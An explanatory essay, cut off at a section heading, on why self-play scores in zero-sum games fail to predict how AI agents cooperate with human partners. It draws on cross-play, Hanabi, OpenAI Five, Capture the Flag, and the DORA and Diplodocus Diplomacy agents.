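# Why self-play in zero-sum games cannot measure cooperation with human partners, and what evaluation should replace it

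## What self-play, zero-sum games and partner tests are

Self-play is a way of training and testing game-playing programs in which copies of one program fill every seat in the game. Programs that learned by self-play have beaten leading human players of Go, poker and the video game Dota 2, and have passed human strength at chess, but all four games are contests. Much of what people now want from AI systems is help with a shared task, often one where the person and the program each have information the other lacks. A program's results with or against its own copies are a poor guide to how well it will work with a human partner. Researchers have therefore built tests that pair the program with a different program, an imitation of a person, or a person.

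### The vocabulary of games

An agent is any program or person that acts in a game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has seen so far, such as a driver's rule of always braking when the light turns amber. The rule may involve chance. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function that takes the history of observations and returns a probability for each possible action. A reward is the number an agent receives for what happens in the game, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward.

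In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to a constant, so one side's gain is the others' loss, as when two people divide a cake. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Game Theory Course* explains that "constant-sum" is the stricter name; textbooks set the constant to zero for convenience. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so they share a goal, as when two people carrying a sofa upstairs either both succeed or both fail.

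Games also differ in what the players can see. Players of chess and Go see the whole state of the game, while poker is a game of partial information, in which each player sees only part of it. Cooperative tasks can also involve partial information, such as when one person reads assembly instructions over the phone to another who has the parts.

A best response is the policy that scores highest with, or against, a given set of other players. If your friend always brings too much food to a picnic, your best response is to bring drinks. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two friends who both go to the station clock whenever they lose each other are in equilibrium, because either would wait longer by going somewhere else. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy is also a minimax policy, which has the best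 guaranteed result whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, this policy is to choose each option with equal probability, and Brown and Sandholm (2019) note in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that an opponent can then expect a tie at best.

A convention is a shared but arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if the partner follows it too, and the usual example is driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with eating and sleeping, which are not conventions because everyone does them without having had to settle on them. The philosopher David Lewis reduced convention to a small game, described in *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equally good equilibria, and nothing in the game favours either.

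### Self-play as training and as a test

Self-play training can start with a policy that moves at random. The program plays both sides of a game, and at the end each side gets the reward set by the rules. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that moves that led to good results become more likely. The adjusted policy plays both sides of the next game, and the cycle repeats. The method needs no records of human games, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Many projects also use older versions of the program as opponents, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, count this as self-play too.

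Self-play succeeded quickly in board games. Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, when experts thought such play was at least ten years away. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and random play, and learned from a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

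The program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). Its successor, Pluribus, then beat professionals in six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm computed the core of Pluribus's strategy by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server.

Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Berner and colleagues' program, OpenAI Five, played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Copies of a single policy, with nearly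 identical views of the game, controlled all five heroes on its team. The win rate therefore measures how a team of copies does against a team of people, and is little evidence of how well a team that mixes the two would play.

In a common-payoff game the training loop is the same, except that the copies are on the same team. The algorithm searches for the policy that earns the highest shared reward when every player uses it.

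When self-play is used as a test, what it can measure depends on the game. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a program's result against its own copy is useless as a measure of skill. Whatever one copy wins the other loses, so the average is zero for a champion and a beginner alike. Developers of competitive programs instead report a win rate against an earlier version, a rival program or a human professional. In a common-payoff game, the copies share their reward, so their average rises with skill, and researchers report this average as a self-play score. Unlike a win rate at chess, which comes from play against others, a self-play score in a cooperative game involves only the program and its copies.

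### The self-play score, the cross-play score and the gap

In a two-player common-payoff game, J(a, b) is the expected score when agent a sits in the first seat and agent b in the second. The expectation averages over the random deal and any randomness in the two policies. This notation follows Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the arithmetic for a whole group of agents. A researcher trains several of them separately by the same method, usually by running one program several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training). Every agent then plays with every agent, itself included, and the scores go into a square table. Here is an invented one for three agents and a game with a maximum of 25 points:

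| First seat ↓ / second seat → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 11 | 3 | 21 |

The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal, where each agent plays with its own copy:

[J(A, A) + J(B, B) + J(C, C)] / 3 = (20 + 19 + 21) / 3 = 20

The cross-play score is the mean of the other six cells:

(4 + 10 + 6 + 2 + 11 + 3) / 6 = 6

The gap is the difference between them, 20 − 6 = 14 points. The three agents look equally strong on the diagonal, but they lose most of their points when paired with each other, which suggests that each has settled on conventions the others do not follow. A and C together score about half of what they score in self-play, so they may share some conventions, while B scores poorly with both. J(A, B) and J(B, A) differ because one player has to move first.

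*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that approach each other and can avoid a collision by swerving in compatible directions. Self-play teaches each pair either to swerve left or to swerve right, and which one they learn is random. If a safe pass scores 1 and a crash scores 0, robots trained together score 1, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time and average 0.5.

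Wolski and colleagues observed that real cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, much as they do in the table above, so a mean over two or three seeds can mislead. A small gap also doesn't prove that agents play well. Three agents that scored 3 points with every partner would have a gap of zero but be useless. Wolski and colleagues therefore discarded every version of their training program whose self-play score fell below a threshold before they compared the rest.

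### Who the partner can be

A test of cooperation depends on who sits in the other seat. Five kinds of partner appear in the research, in rough order of their distance from the agent under test:

- A copy of the agent. The test is cheap, and the partner follows every convention the agent follows, because it has the same policy.
- An agent trained separately by the same method. This is the cross-play of the table above, and it checks whether the method arrives at compatible conventions each time it runs.
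- A held-out set of programs, which the agent never met in training. They may come from other learning methods or from rules that a programmer wrote by hand. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses the name inter-algorithm cross-play for tests with partners from other learning methods, and intra-algorithm cross-play for tests within one method.
- A human proxy, a program trained on human play that stands in for a person during testing. The simplest kind comes from behaviour cloning, which means training a model to predict and copy the actions in recorded human play. A proxy never tires, and every laboratory can test against the same one, but the result is only as good as the imitation.
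- A person. Nothing else measures human partnership directly, and nothing else costs as much. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, list the trouble of recruiting players and of collecting enough games before fatigue sets in. They also noticed that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

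Two research problems have grown up around unfamiliar partners, and they make different assumptions about who the partner is.

Ad hoc teamwork, the older and broader of the two, means cooperating with unfamiliar partners of any origin without agreeing on a plan beforehand. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) poses it as a formal challenge and illustrates it with strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. They do not all speak the same language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The designer controls only one agent and must accept whatever teammates it is given, though the agent may study them during play and adjust. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which have to work together in ordinary language with no protocol agreed in advance.

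Zero-shot coordination means cooperating at first meeting with a partner trained separately by the same published method. Hu and colleagues introduced it with the example of several firms whose self-driving cars must share the road. The firms may agree on how to train their cars, but not on what the cars will then do. In the pure form of the problem, the agents have no time to adapt once they meet, but each can rely on its partner's designer having also prepared for a stranger.

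A game with ten levers shows how much that assumption matters. Two players each pull one lever without conferring. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth; otherwise they score nothing. The nine have no labels that both players could use to single one out. If an ad hoc teammate is paired with an agent from ordinary self-play, that agent will have settled on one of the nine, but the teammate can't tell which. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response is to pick among the nine at random, for an expected score of 1/9, or about 0.11. The tenth lever would score nothing, because self-play agents never pull it. In zero-shot coordination, the partner was also built to coordinate with strangers, so both players can reason that only the tenth lever stands out, and both score 0.9.

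Researchers define zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork in different ways. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all players have identical rewards. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by training method, which is the same for all partners in zero-shot coordination but may differ in ad hoc teamwork. Under the second definition, playing with a human partner is always ad hoc teamwork, because no person learned the game by running the agent's algorithm.

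### The rules of Hanabi

Much of the evidence on cooperation under partial information comes from Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players form one team. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold four or five cards and see every hand but their own. They try to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand, and uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit on its stack. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after somebody draws the last card. The team scores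 a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but under the published rules it scores 0 if it loses all its lives. Some early research instead counted the cards on the stacks at that point, so its scores look higher.

Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints that a team can give in a game, too few to tell everyone both the colour and the rank of each card they need. Good players therefore read more into a hint than it literally contains. If the red stack is still empty and a player learns that a single card is red, they will often guess that it is the red 1 and play it, since a teammate probably wouldn't have used a hint token otherwise. Experienced players build elaborate conventions on such guesses, and self-play agents develop their own, but a partner who does not share the convention learns only that one card is red.

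## Why self-play strength carries over to opponents but not to partners

A program trained only by playing itself first meets a person when the match begins. People take different risks and make mistakes that its copies never made, yet programs trained this way have beaten champions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the competitive nature of the games is why these programs do not fail against people. For two-player games, a theorem John von Neumann published in 1928 supports this explanation and helps explain why the same programs can be bad partners.

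### What a minimax policy guarantees

Let u(x, y) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses policy x and player 2 uses policy y. In a zero-sum game player 2 receives −u(x, y), so player 2 wants u to be as small as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that in every finite game of this kind

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

The left side is the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee against any opponent. The middle is the lowest upper limit player 2 can put on player 1's average payoff. Both equal v, the value of the game.

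City, University of London's *Two player zero sum games* includes a game in which each player has four options. Depending on what player 2 does, player 1 gets 4, 3, 2 or 5 from the first option and 7, 5, 2 or 3 from the third, so either one guarantees at least 2. Player 1 can't guarantee more, because player 2's third option never gives player 1 more than 2. The value of the game is therefore 2. If player 2 picks a different option by mistake, player 1 gets between 3 and 7 from either the first or third option.

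A game can have several equilibria, and separate training runs may settle on different ones. In a two-player zero-sum game this does no harm. Suppose that x and y form one equilibrium, and x′ and y′ another. The letters in this table stand for player 1's average payoffs:

| | Player 2 uses y | Player 2 uses y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses x | a | b |
| Player 1 uses x′ | c | d |

Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria of a zero-sum game, and let a, b, c and d be player 1's payoffs at (x, y), (x, y′), (x′, y) and (x′, y′). At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At (x, y), player 2 can't lower the payoff by switching to y′, so a ≤ b, and player 1 can't raise it by switching to x′, so c ≤ a. At (x′, y′), the same reasoning gives b ≤ d and d ≤ c. Therefore a ≤ b ≤ d ≤ c ≤ a, so all four payoffs are equal. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Zero Sum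 Games*, prove that (x, y′) and (x′, y) are equilibria too. The equilibria are therefore interchangeable, and a player doesn't need to know which one the opponent has learned.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) point out in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, which in these games means a minimax policy. The program's average score therefore can't fall below the game's value v, even against a person it has never played, whatever mistakes that person makes.

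A minimax policy guarantees only a minimum average result. In rock-paper-scissors, it ties on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every time. A program can win at zero-sum games without learning anything about the person it is playing.

### When a partner makes a mistake

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference between opponents and partners with two small games. In both, the AI goes left or right, and the human sees this and then goes left or right too. One set of payoffs is enough to show both games:

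| AI's move | Human goes left | Human goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

In the zero-sum game, these are the AI's payoffs, and the human wants them low. A human who plays well will go left whichever way the AI goes, so the AI expects 1 from going left and 3 from going right, and it goes right. If the human then goes right by mistake, the AI gets 7 instead of 3.

In the common-payoff game, both players receive the number in the table. A human who plays well will now go right whichever way the AI goes, so the AI goes left for an expected payoff of 8. If the human goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the table.

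Whether left was a sensible move depends on how often people make that mistake. If they make it with probability p after either move, going left earns 8 − 7p on average and going right earns 7 − 4p, so going right is better once p is above one third. Self-play gives the program no way to estimate p for a person, because by the end of training its partner is a copy that reliably chooses the move that earns 8.

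### When a partner has learned another convention

A partnership can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, for example, two players score only if they pull the same lever.

A program that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine 1-point levers and has a self-play score of 1.0. Two programs from separate runs match one time in nine, so their cross-play score is only about 0.11. A program that always pulls the 0.9-point lever does slightly worse with its copy and far better with others of its kind:

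| What the program pulls | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine 1-point levers | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| The 0.9-point lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The self-play score ranks these programs wrongly for anyone who wants to pair them with strangers. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, programs trained by ordinary self-play scored 1.0 in training but failed with separately trained partners. Programs trained with Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues developed, chose the 0.9-point lever instead.

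If both players in the earlier table instead receive the same payoff, the two equilibria require only that b and c are no larger than a or d, so b and c can be as small as you like. For two programs that have settled on different 1-point levers, a and d are 1 while b and c are 0.

Unlike these programs, people can solve such games with focal points, options that stand out because of what both players already know. Hu and colleagues mention the problem of two friends who lose each other in New York and must each guess where the other will go. The levers in the experiment gave the programs no focal points, but a person looking at ten real levers might well choose the one on the far left.

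### When each player knows something the other doesn't

Partial information adds to the problem because the players now need a code. Suppose a prize is in the left or the right box, with equal probability. One player sees which box and can switch on either a red or a green lamp. The other sees only the lamp and opens a box. Both score 1 if the box holds the prize and 0 otherwise.

Red can mean left and green right, or the reverse, and both codes are perfect. Self-play will find one of them, and nothing in the process favors either.

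| Sender's code ↓ / receiver's code → | Red means left | Red means right |
|---|---|---|
| Red means left | 1 | 0 |
| Red means right | 0 | 1 |

Players with opposite codes fail every time. If the receiver ignored the lamp and guessed, they would find the prize half the time. If each training run is equally likely to produce either code, the cross-play score is 0.5, the same as guessing, even though every program scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself.

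More boxes make agreement less likely. With ten boxes and ten lamp colours, there are 3,628,800 perfect codes. Two codes chosen at random agree on one colour on average, so the expected score is 1/10, which is again no better than guessing.

Real programs have invented such codes. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi agents that trained together and learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give language as the clearest example. A program that learned a cooperative game with free-form messages by self-play alone would almost certainly not end up using English, and would do badly with an English speaker. This wouldn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, because a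 player gains nothing by being understood.

### Equal scores, different partners

Both lamp codes earn a perfect self-play score, so the scores can't be used to predict which program will work with a person who takes red to mean left. That person will always succeed with one program and always fail with the other.

A win rate in a two-player contest doesn't measure cooperation, because neither player has a partner. In a team contest there are partners, but they are usually copies of the same agent. Suppose two teams of two play ten rounds of the lamp game side by side, and the team that finds more prizes wins. If each team is a pair of copies and the two teams use opposite codes, both will find all ten prizes. They will draw with each other and have identical records against everybody else. But if a person who takes red to mean left replaces one copy on each team, the team whose code matches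 the person's will still find ten prizes, and the other will find none.

Two programs with the same competitive record can therefore differ as much as possible in how well they play with a person. More games against opponents wouldn't reveal this difference, because it affects the result only when the partner changes.

### Joining a group that already has conventions

Lerer and Peysakhovich call two equilibria incompatible if play is no longer in equilibrium when some players follow one and the rest follow the other. Two-player zero-sum games have no incompatible equilibria, because their equilibria are interchangeable, but coordination games can have many. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to avoid crashes in simulation, then drives on the wrong side of the road in the country where it is deployed.

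In a simple traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals, and each saw only the squares near it. Repeated training runs produced two conventions, which differed in the side of the road the agents used. Agents earned high rewards with the partners they had trained with and lower rewards with agents that had learned the other convention.

The researchers then gave the learning program a small number of recorded moves from the group it was going to join. With these moves added, self-play settled on the group's convention, and the agent earned nearly as much as if it had trained with the group. Copying the recorded moves without self-play worked less well. So self-play can teach an agent most of what it needs to know about traffic, but it can't teach the agent which side of the road the group drives on.

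Repeating self-play until it finds the partners' convention is not a reliable alternative. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of the Stag Hunt, in which players must take a risk together to earn a larger reward. The test partners followed a convention that ordinary self-play very rarely found.

Their method assumes that the group is already in some equilibrium. That is reasonable for driving on the right, which nearly everyone does. Carroll and colleagues dropped this assumption because people make mistakes and their play may not be an equilibrium. A program may therefore face an unfamiliar convention and partners who follow it imperfectly. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people in cooperative games, even with infinite computing power and memory. Longer training may bring the program closer to an equilibrium, but there may be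 countless equilibria, and people may use only a few of them.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even against opponents, the guarantee covers only games between two players, or between two teams whose members act as one. Bakhtin and colleagues treat Dota 2 as equivalent to a two-player game because teammates share all their information. If teammates have different information, they face a coordination problem within their team, much like the one in the lamp game.

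Trained programs also only approximate a minimax policy. After OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, Berner and colleagues trained a second program with the final version of their software, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games. In a balanced game, no opponent can expect to beat a minimax policy more than half the time, so OpenAI Five's policy must have been far from minimax. Some members of the public found weaknesses too. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against OpenAI Five, and one team won ten of those, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

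Something similar happened in Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of their agents. On one fixed map, the testers studied the agents' favourite routes, drew plans and talked to each other throughout. After six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of games. The agents were strong against most people, but this was shown only for particular opponents and maps, and no theorem guaranteed that it would extend to others.

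The theorem does not cover six-player poker. With more than two players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a result against everyone, because the other players' choices can combine to hurt the player who uses it. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the program Pluribus nevertheless came out ahead over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals drawn from a pool of 13.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) offers a possible explanation. Some multiplayer games are collections of two-player contests, one for each pair of players, with a fixed total to share out. If a game is close enough to this form and also meets a stability condition, a policy learned by self-play can lose only a limited amount against new opponents. The paper conjectures that Texas hold 'em, the kind of poker Pluribus played, is such a game. Its evidence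 comes from Leduc poker, a much smaller game, where a standard self-play algorithm chose policies in a region that fits this description well.

If that is right, self-play succeeded in six-player poker because the players have little need to cooperate, and the number of players matters less than whether they must cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same distinction when they call six-player poker "highly adversarial" and contrast it with Diplomacy, where seven players need allies.

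### People and programs on the same team

Two of the best-known projects in competitive games also put people and programs on the same side, and both reported good results.

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as its four teammates. OpenAI (2019) let people take over some of the heroes and was surprised at how well it worked, because it had assumed this would need special training. In one match, two commentators played on each side, with the program controlling their teammates. One commentator, Sheever, said afterwards that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". Testers said that they felt supported, learned from the program and enjoyed themselves.

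These are impressions, and OpenAI published no measure of teamwork with them. The public then played 35,466 cooperative games over four days. The totals that Engadget reproduced include wins and losses for the competitive games but only a count for the cooperative ones. Without a win rate or a comparison with all-human teams, nobody can tell from these figures how much the program helped its partners. Dota 2 is also a mild test of partial information, since teammates see almost the same things.

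For the *Capture the Flag* study, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games. Each played seven games in teams of two, with teammates and opponents drawn at random from people and two types of agent. Participants did not know which players were human and could not communicate. Teams of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5 percent chance of winning. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

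This is better evidence than the Dota 2 games provide, and the survey in particular suggests that such agents need not be bad teammates. But the agents trained together in a population of 30 rather than by pure self-play, so each had already played alongside many partners with different habits.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the advantage in both games may come from the program's individual ability rather than coordination with people. The Capture the Flag figures fit this reply. The agents hit their targets 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for humans, and responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than people did, so aim was only part of their strength. But an agent that can find its way, defend the base and capture flags by itself can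 win with a teammate it hardly coordinates with.

The study's rating system could not settle the matter either. It used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning. To apply them to teams, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400))

Here R_blue and R_red are the two sums. A team of players rated 1,000 and 1,600 has the same predicted chance of winning as a team of two players rated 1,300. The formula has no term for whether two particular players help each other or get in each other's way, which is what someone choosing a partner needs to know.

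### Does general ability make a good partner?

A partner needs many of the same skills as an opponent, such as knowing the rules, planning ahead and predicting what will happen next. A program that gets lost on the map will be a poor teammate as well as a weak opponent. Across the whole range from beginners to champions, stronger players are therefore probably more useful partners.

In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opponents from Capture the Flag, so that two copies of an agent fetched flags together on unfamiliar maps. The agent that competed best averaged 37 flags a match, though it had never trained for this task. A weaker competitor, trained by self-play, averaged 9.

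The game's own scripted players did not follow the pattern. All five skill levels, from very low to very high, averaged about 14 flags. Their settings control things like aim, reaction time and aggression, which are of little use when there is nobody to fight. Competitive strength carried over to the shared task when it came from skills that the task also needed. Because the partners were always copies of each other, the experiment could not show what happens when partners have different conventions.

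How much general ability helps depends on the task. If two people pick apples in separate rows, the better picker is the better partner, because their baskets add up. In the lamp game, a brilliant partner with the wrong code is less useful than one who guesses. Most shared work falls between these cases, and it is closer to the lamp game the more each partner has to rely on what only the other can see.

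A win rate can help weed out programs that can't play. But among programs that all beat champions, the remaining differences in skill may matter little to a human partner, while a difference in conventions can still decide whether the pair succeeds. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to pair programs of similar competitive strength with the same human partners and compare the results.

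## Diplomacy: one algorithm in a two-player and a seven-player game

If self-play prepares a program for opponents but not for partners, the same training method should succeed in a two-player contest but do less well when players need allies. The board game Diplomacy allows something close to a controlled test because it has two-player and seven-player versions with the same map and rules. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents for both versions with one self-play algorithm. The two-player agent beat some of the best human players. The seven-player agent dominated when copies of it filled most of the seats, but it scored less than an equal share among copies of a strong earlier agent that had learned from human games.

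### Why a support order has to match

In the full game, seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. Players start with three or four centres and about as many units, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. On each turn, everyone writes an order for each unit, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, help an army cross water, or support another unit, including another player's. Normally the players negotiate before they write their orders. In the "no-press" version, they exchange no messages and have to guess each other's plans from the moves.

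One unit can't drive out one defender, so most attacks need support. The support order names the exact move it backs, and it does nothing if the other unit does something else. Suppose an English fleet and a French army both border Belgium, where a German army is holding. One of them must move in while the other supports that move:

| | France moves in | France supports England |
|---|---|---|
| England moves in | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
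| England supports France | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

This has the same structure as the lamp game, except that England and France would each prefer to be the one that gains Belgium. A player used to allies that support it will fail with an ally that expects support.

Seven-player Diplomacy is still a zero-sum game. If it ends in a draw, a common scoring system divides one win among the survivors according to the squares of their supply centres:

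score of player i = Cᵢ² / (sum of C² over all players)

Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 percent. The scores always add up to 100 percent, as they do in the two-player version. But with seven players, nobody gets far without allies, who are also their rivals.

### How DORA learned

The agent, DORA, began with random play and no human games. It has two neural networks. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders on a turn, so one network proposes sets of orders to consider. The other estimates each player's final score from a given position.

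On each turn of a training game, the program takes up to 50 proposed sets of orders for each player and treats the turn as a small game in which the players choose among them. It looks for an equilibrium of this small game by regret matching, a procedure that repeatedly plays the game and shifts probability towards choices that would have done better. It usually plays according to that equilibrium, and sometimes picks a proposal at random to explore. The proposal network then learns to predict the equilibrium, and the other network learns to predict this value for the position s:

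r + γ Σₐ σ(a) V(f(s, a))

Here a is a combination of everyone's orders, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, f(s, a) is the position it leads to, and V is the network's current estimate of the scores from there. r is the reward for the position, and γ discounts later rewards.

The program would never learn a good set of orders that the network never proposes, so it also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in a promising set and checks whether any variant does better. In one position from a game against a person, only two sets of orders would dislodge a French army, and random sampling had about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either.

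Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this algorithm converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They have no such proof for seven players.

### The two-player result

The two-player version pits France against Austria. Five players ranked between 1st and 29th on webdiplomacy.net could practise against DORA as often as they liked before playing 26 official games against it. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73 percent as France, which players consider the harder side. It averaged 87 percent overall, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average) of 6 points.

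Good play in Diplomacy involves random choices, so some of that result was luck. After each turn, the researchers subtracted the difference between the value of the orders DORA happened to pick and the average value of the orders it might have picked. This lowered its average to 78 percent. None of the five players had a winning record against it.

DORA was still far from a minimax policy, so the minimax guarantee applied to it only loosely. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of DORA, the best won 90.5 percent of games. That program still won 85.8 percent when DORA searched for extra variants of its orders during play. The human experts found no such weakness, despite their practice. DORA's success therefore shows that it was better than these experts at a game without partners.

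### The seven-player result

With seven equally good players, each can expect a seventh of a win, or 14.3 percent. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. The main comparison was with SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human games and looked for an equilibrium on each turn. They also trained an agent that began self-play with networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose moves during training. This agent is labeled "human-started" in the table, where margins are one standard error.

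| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% ± 0.4% |

Neither weakness nor strength alone explains DORA's results. SearchBot was nearly wiped out when it played among six DORA agents, yet DORA scored no more than an equal share when it played among SearchBots. The clearest evidence comes from two DORA runs that used the same method and differed only in their random seed, yet each did badly when it played among copies of the other. This could not happen with exact equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, because they are interchangeable.

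The comparison between two and seven players is not perfectly controlled. Seven-player games take much more computing, so the seven-player version of DORA had smaller networks and relied on more approximations. A better-trained DORA might have scored higher among SearchBots. The version tested scored 22.8 percent among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people, while SearchBot scored 49.4 percent in the same setting.

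But more self-play can also lower an agent's score. The human-started agent scored 36.3 percent among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and only 28.4 percent after 300,000. Self-play at first improved on human play but later drifted away from it. Self-play had worked in six-player poker, so the problem is more likely to come from the need for allies than from the number of players.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

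The next agent, Diplodocus, keeps DORA's training loop but changes what each player tries to maximise. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on recorded human games. In self-play, player i then maximises

ũᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The policy of player i is πᵢ, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the others. The first term, uᵢ, is the expected score, which is all that ordinary self-play considers. The second is a penalty for departing from τᵢ, the human-imitating policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

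D(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)]

The divergence between the player's policy and the human policy is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as the player favours actions that people rarely choose. λᵢ sets how heavily the player is penalised for this divergence. At zero, the player ignores human habits, and at a very high value it just copies them.

When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy under this utility chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score after action a. Suppose people choose action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent, and B's expected score is a tenth of a win higher. With λ = 0.1, the player picks B 23 percent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it picks B more than 99.9 percent of the time. A small λ allows unusual moves that clearly raise the expected score, but the player still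 chooses between equally good actions in the same proportions as people do, which is what it needs when the choice is a matter of convention. Researchers have since used the same penalty to build simulated human partners for Hanabi.

People don't all play alike, so Diplodocus trains with a mixture of λ values. Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. During a game, the agent models the other players as if each could have any of several values, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with a λ of 0.0001. It therefore predicts human behaviour from others while choosing its own orders almost entirely for the score.

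### The tournament with people

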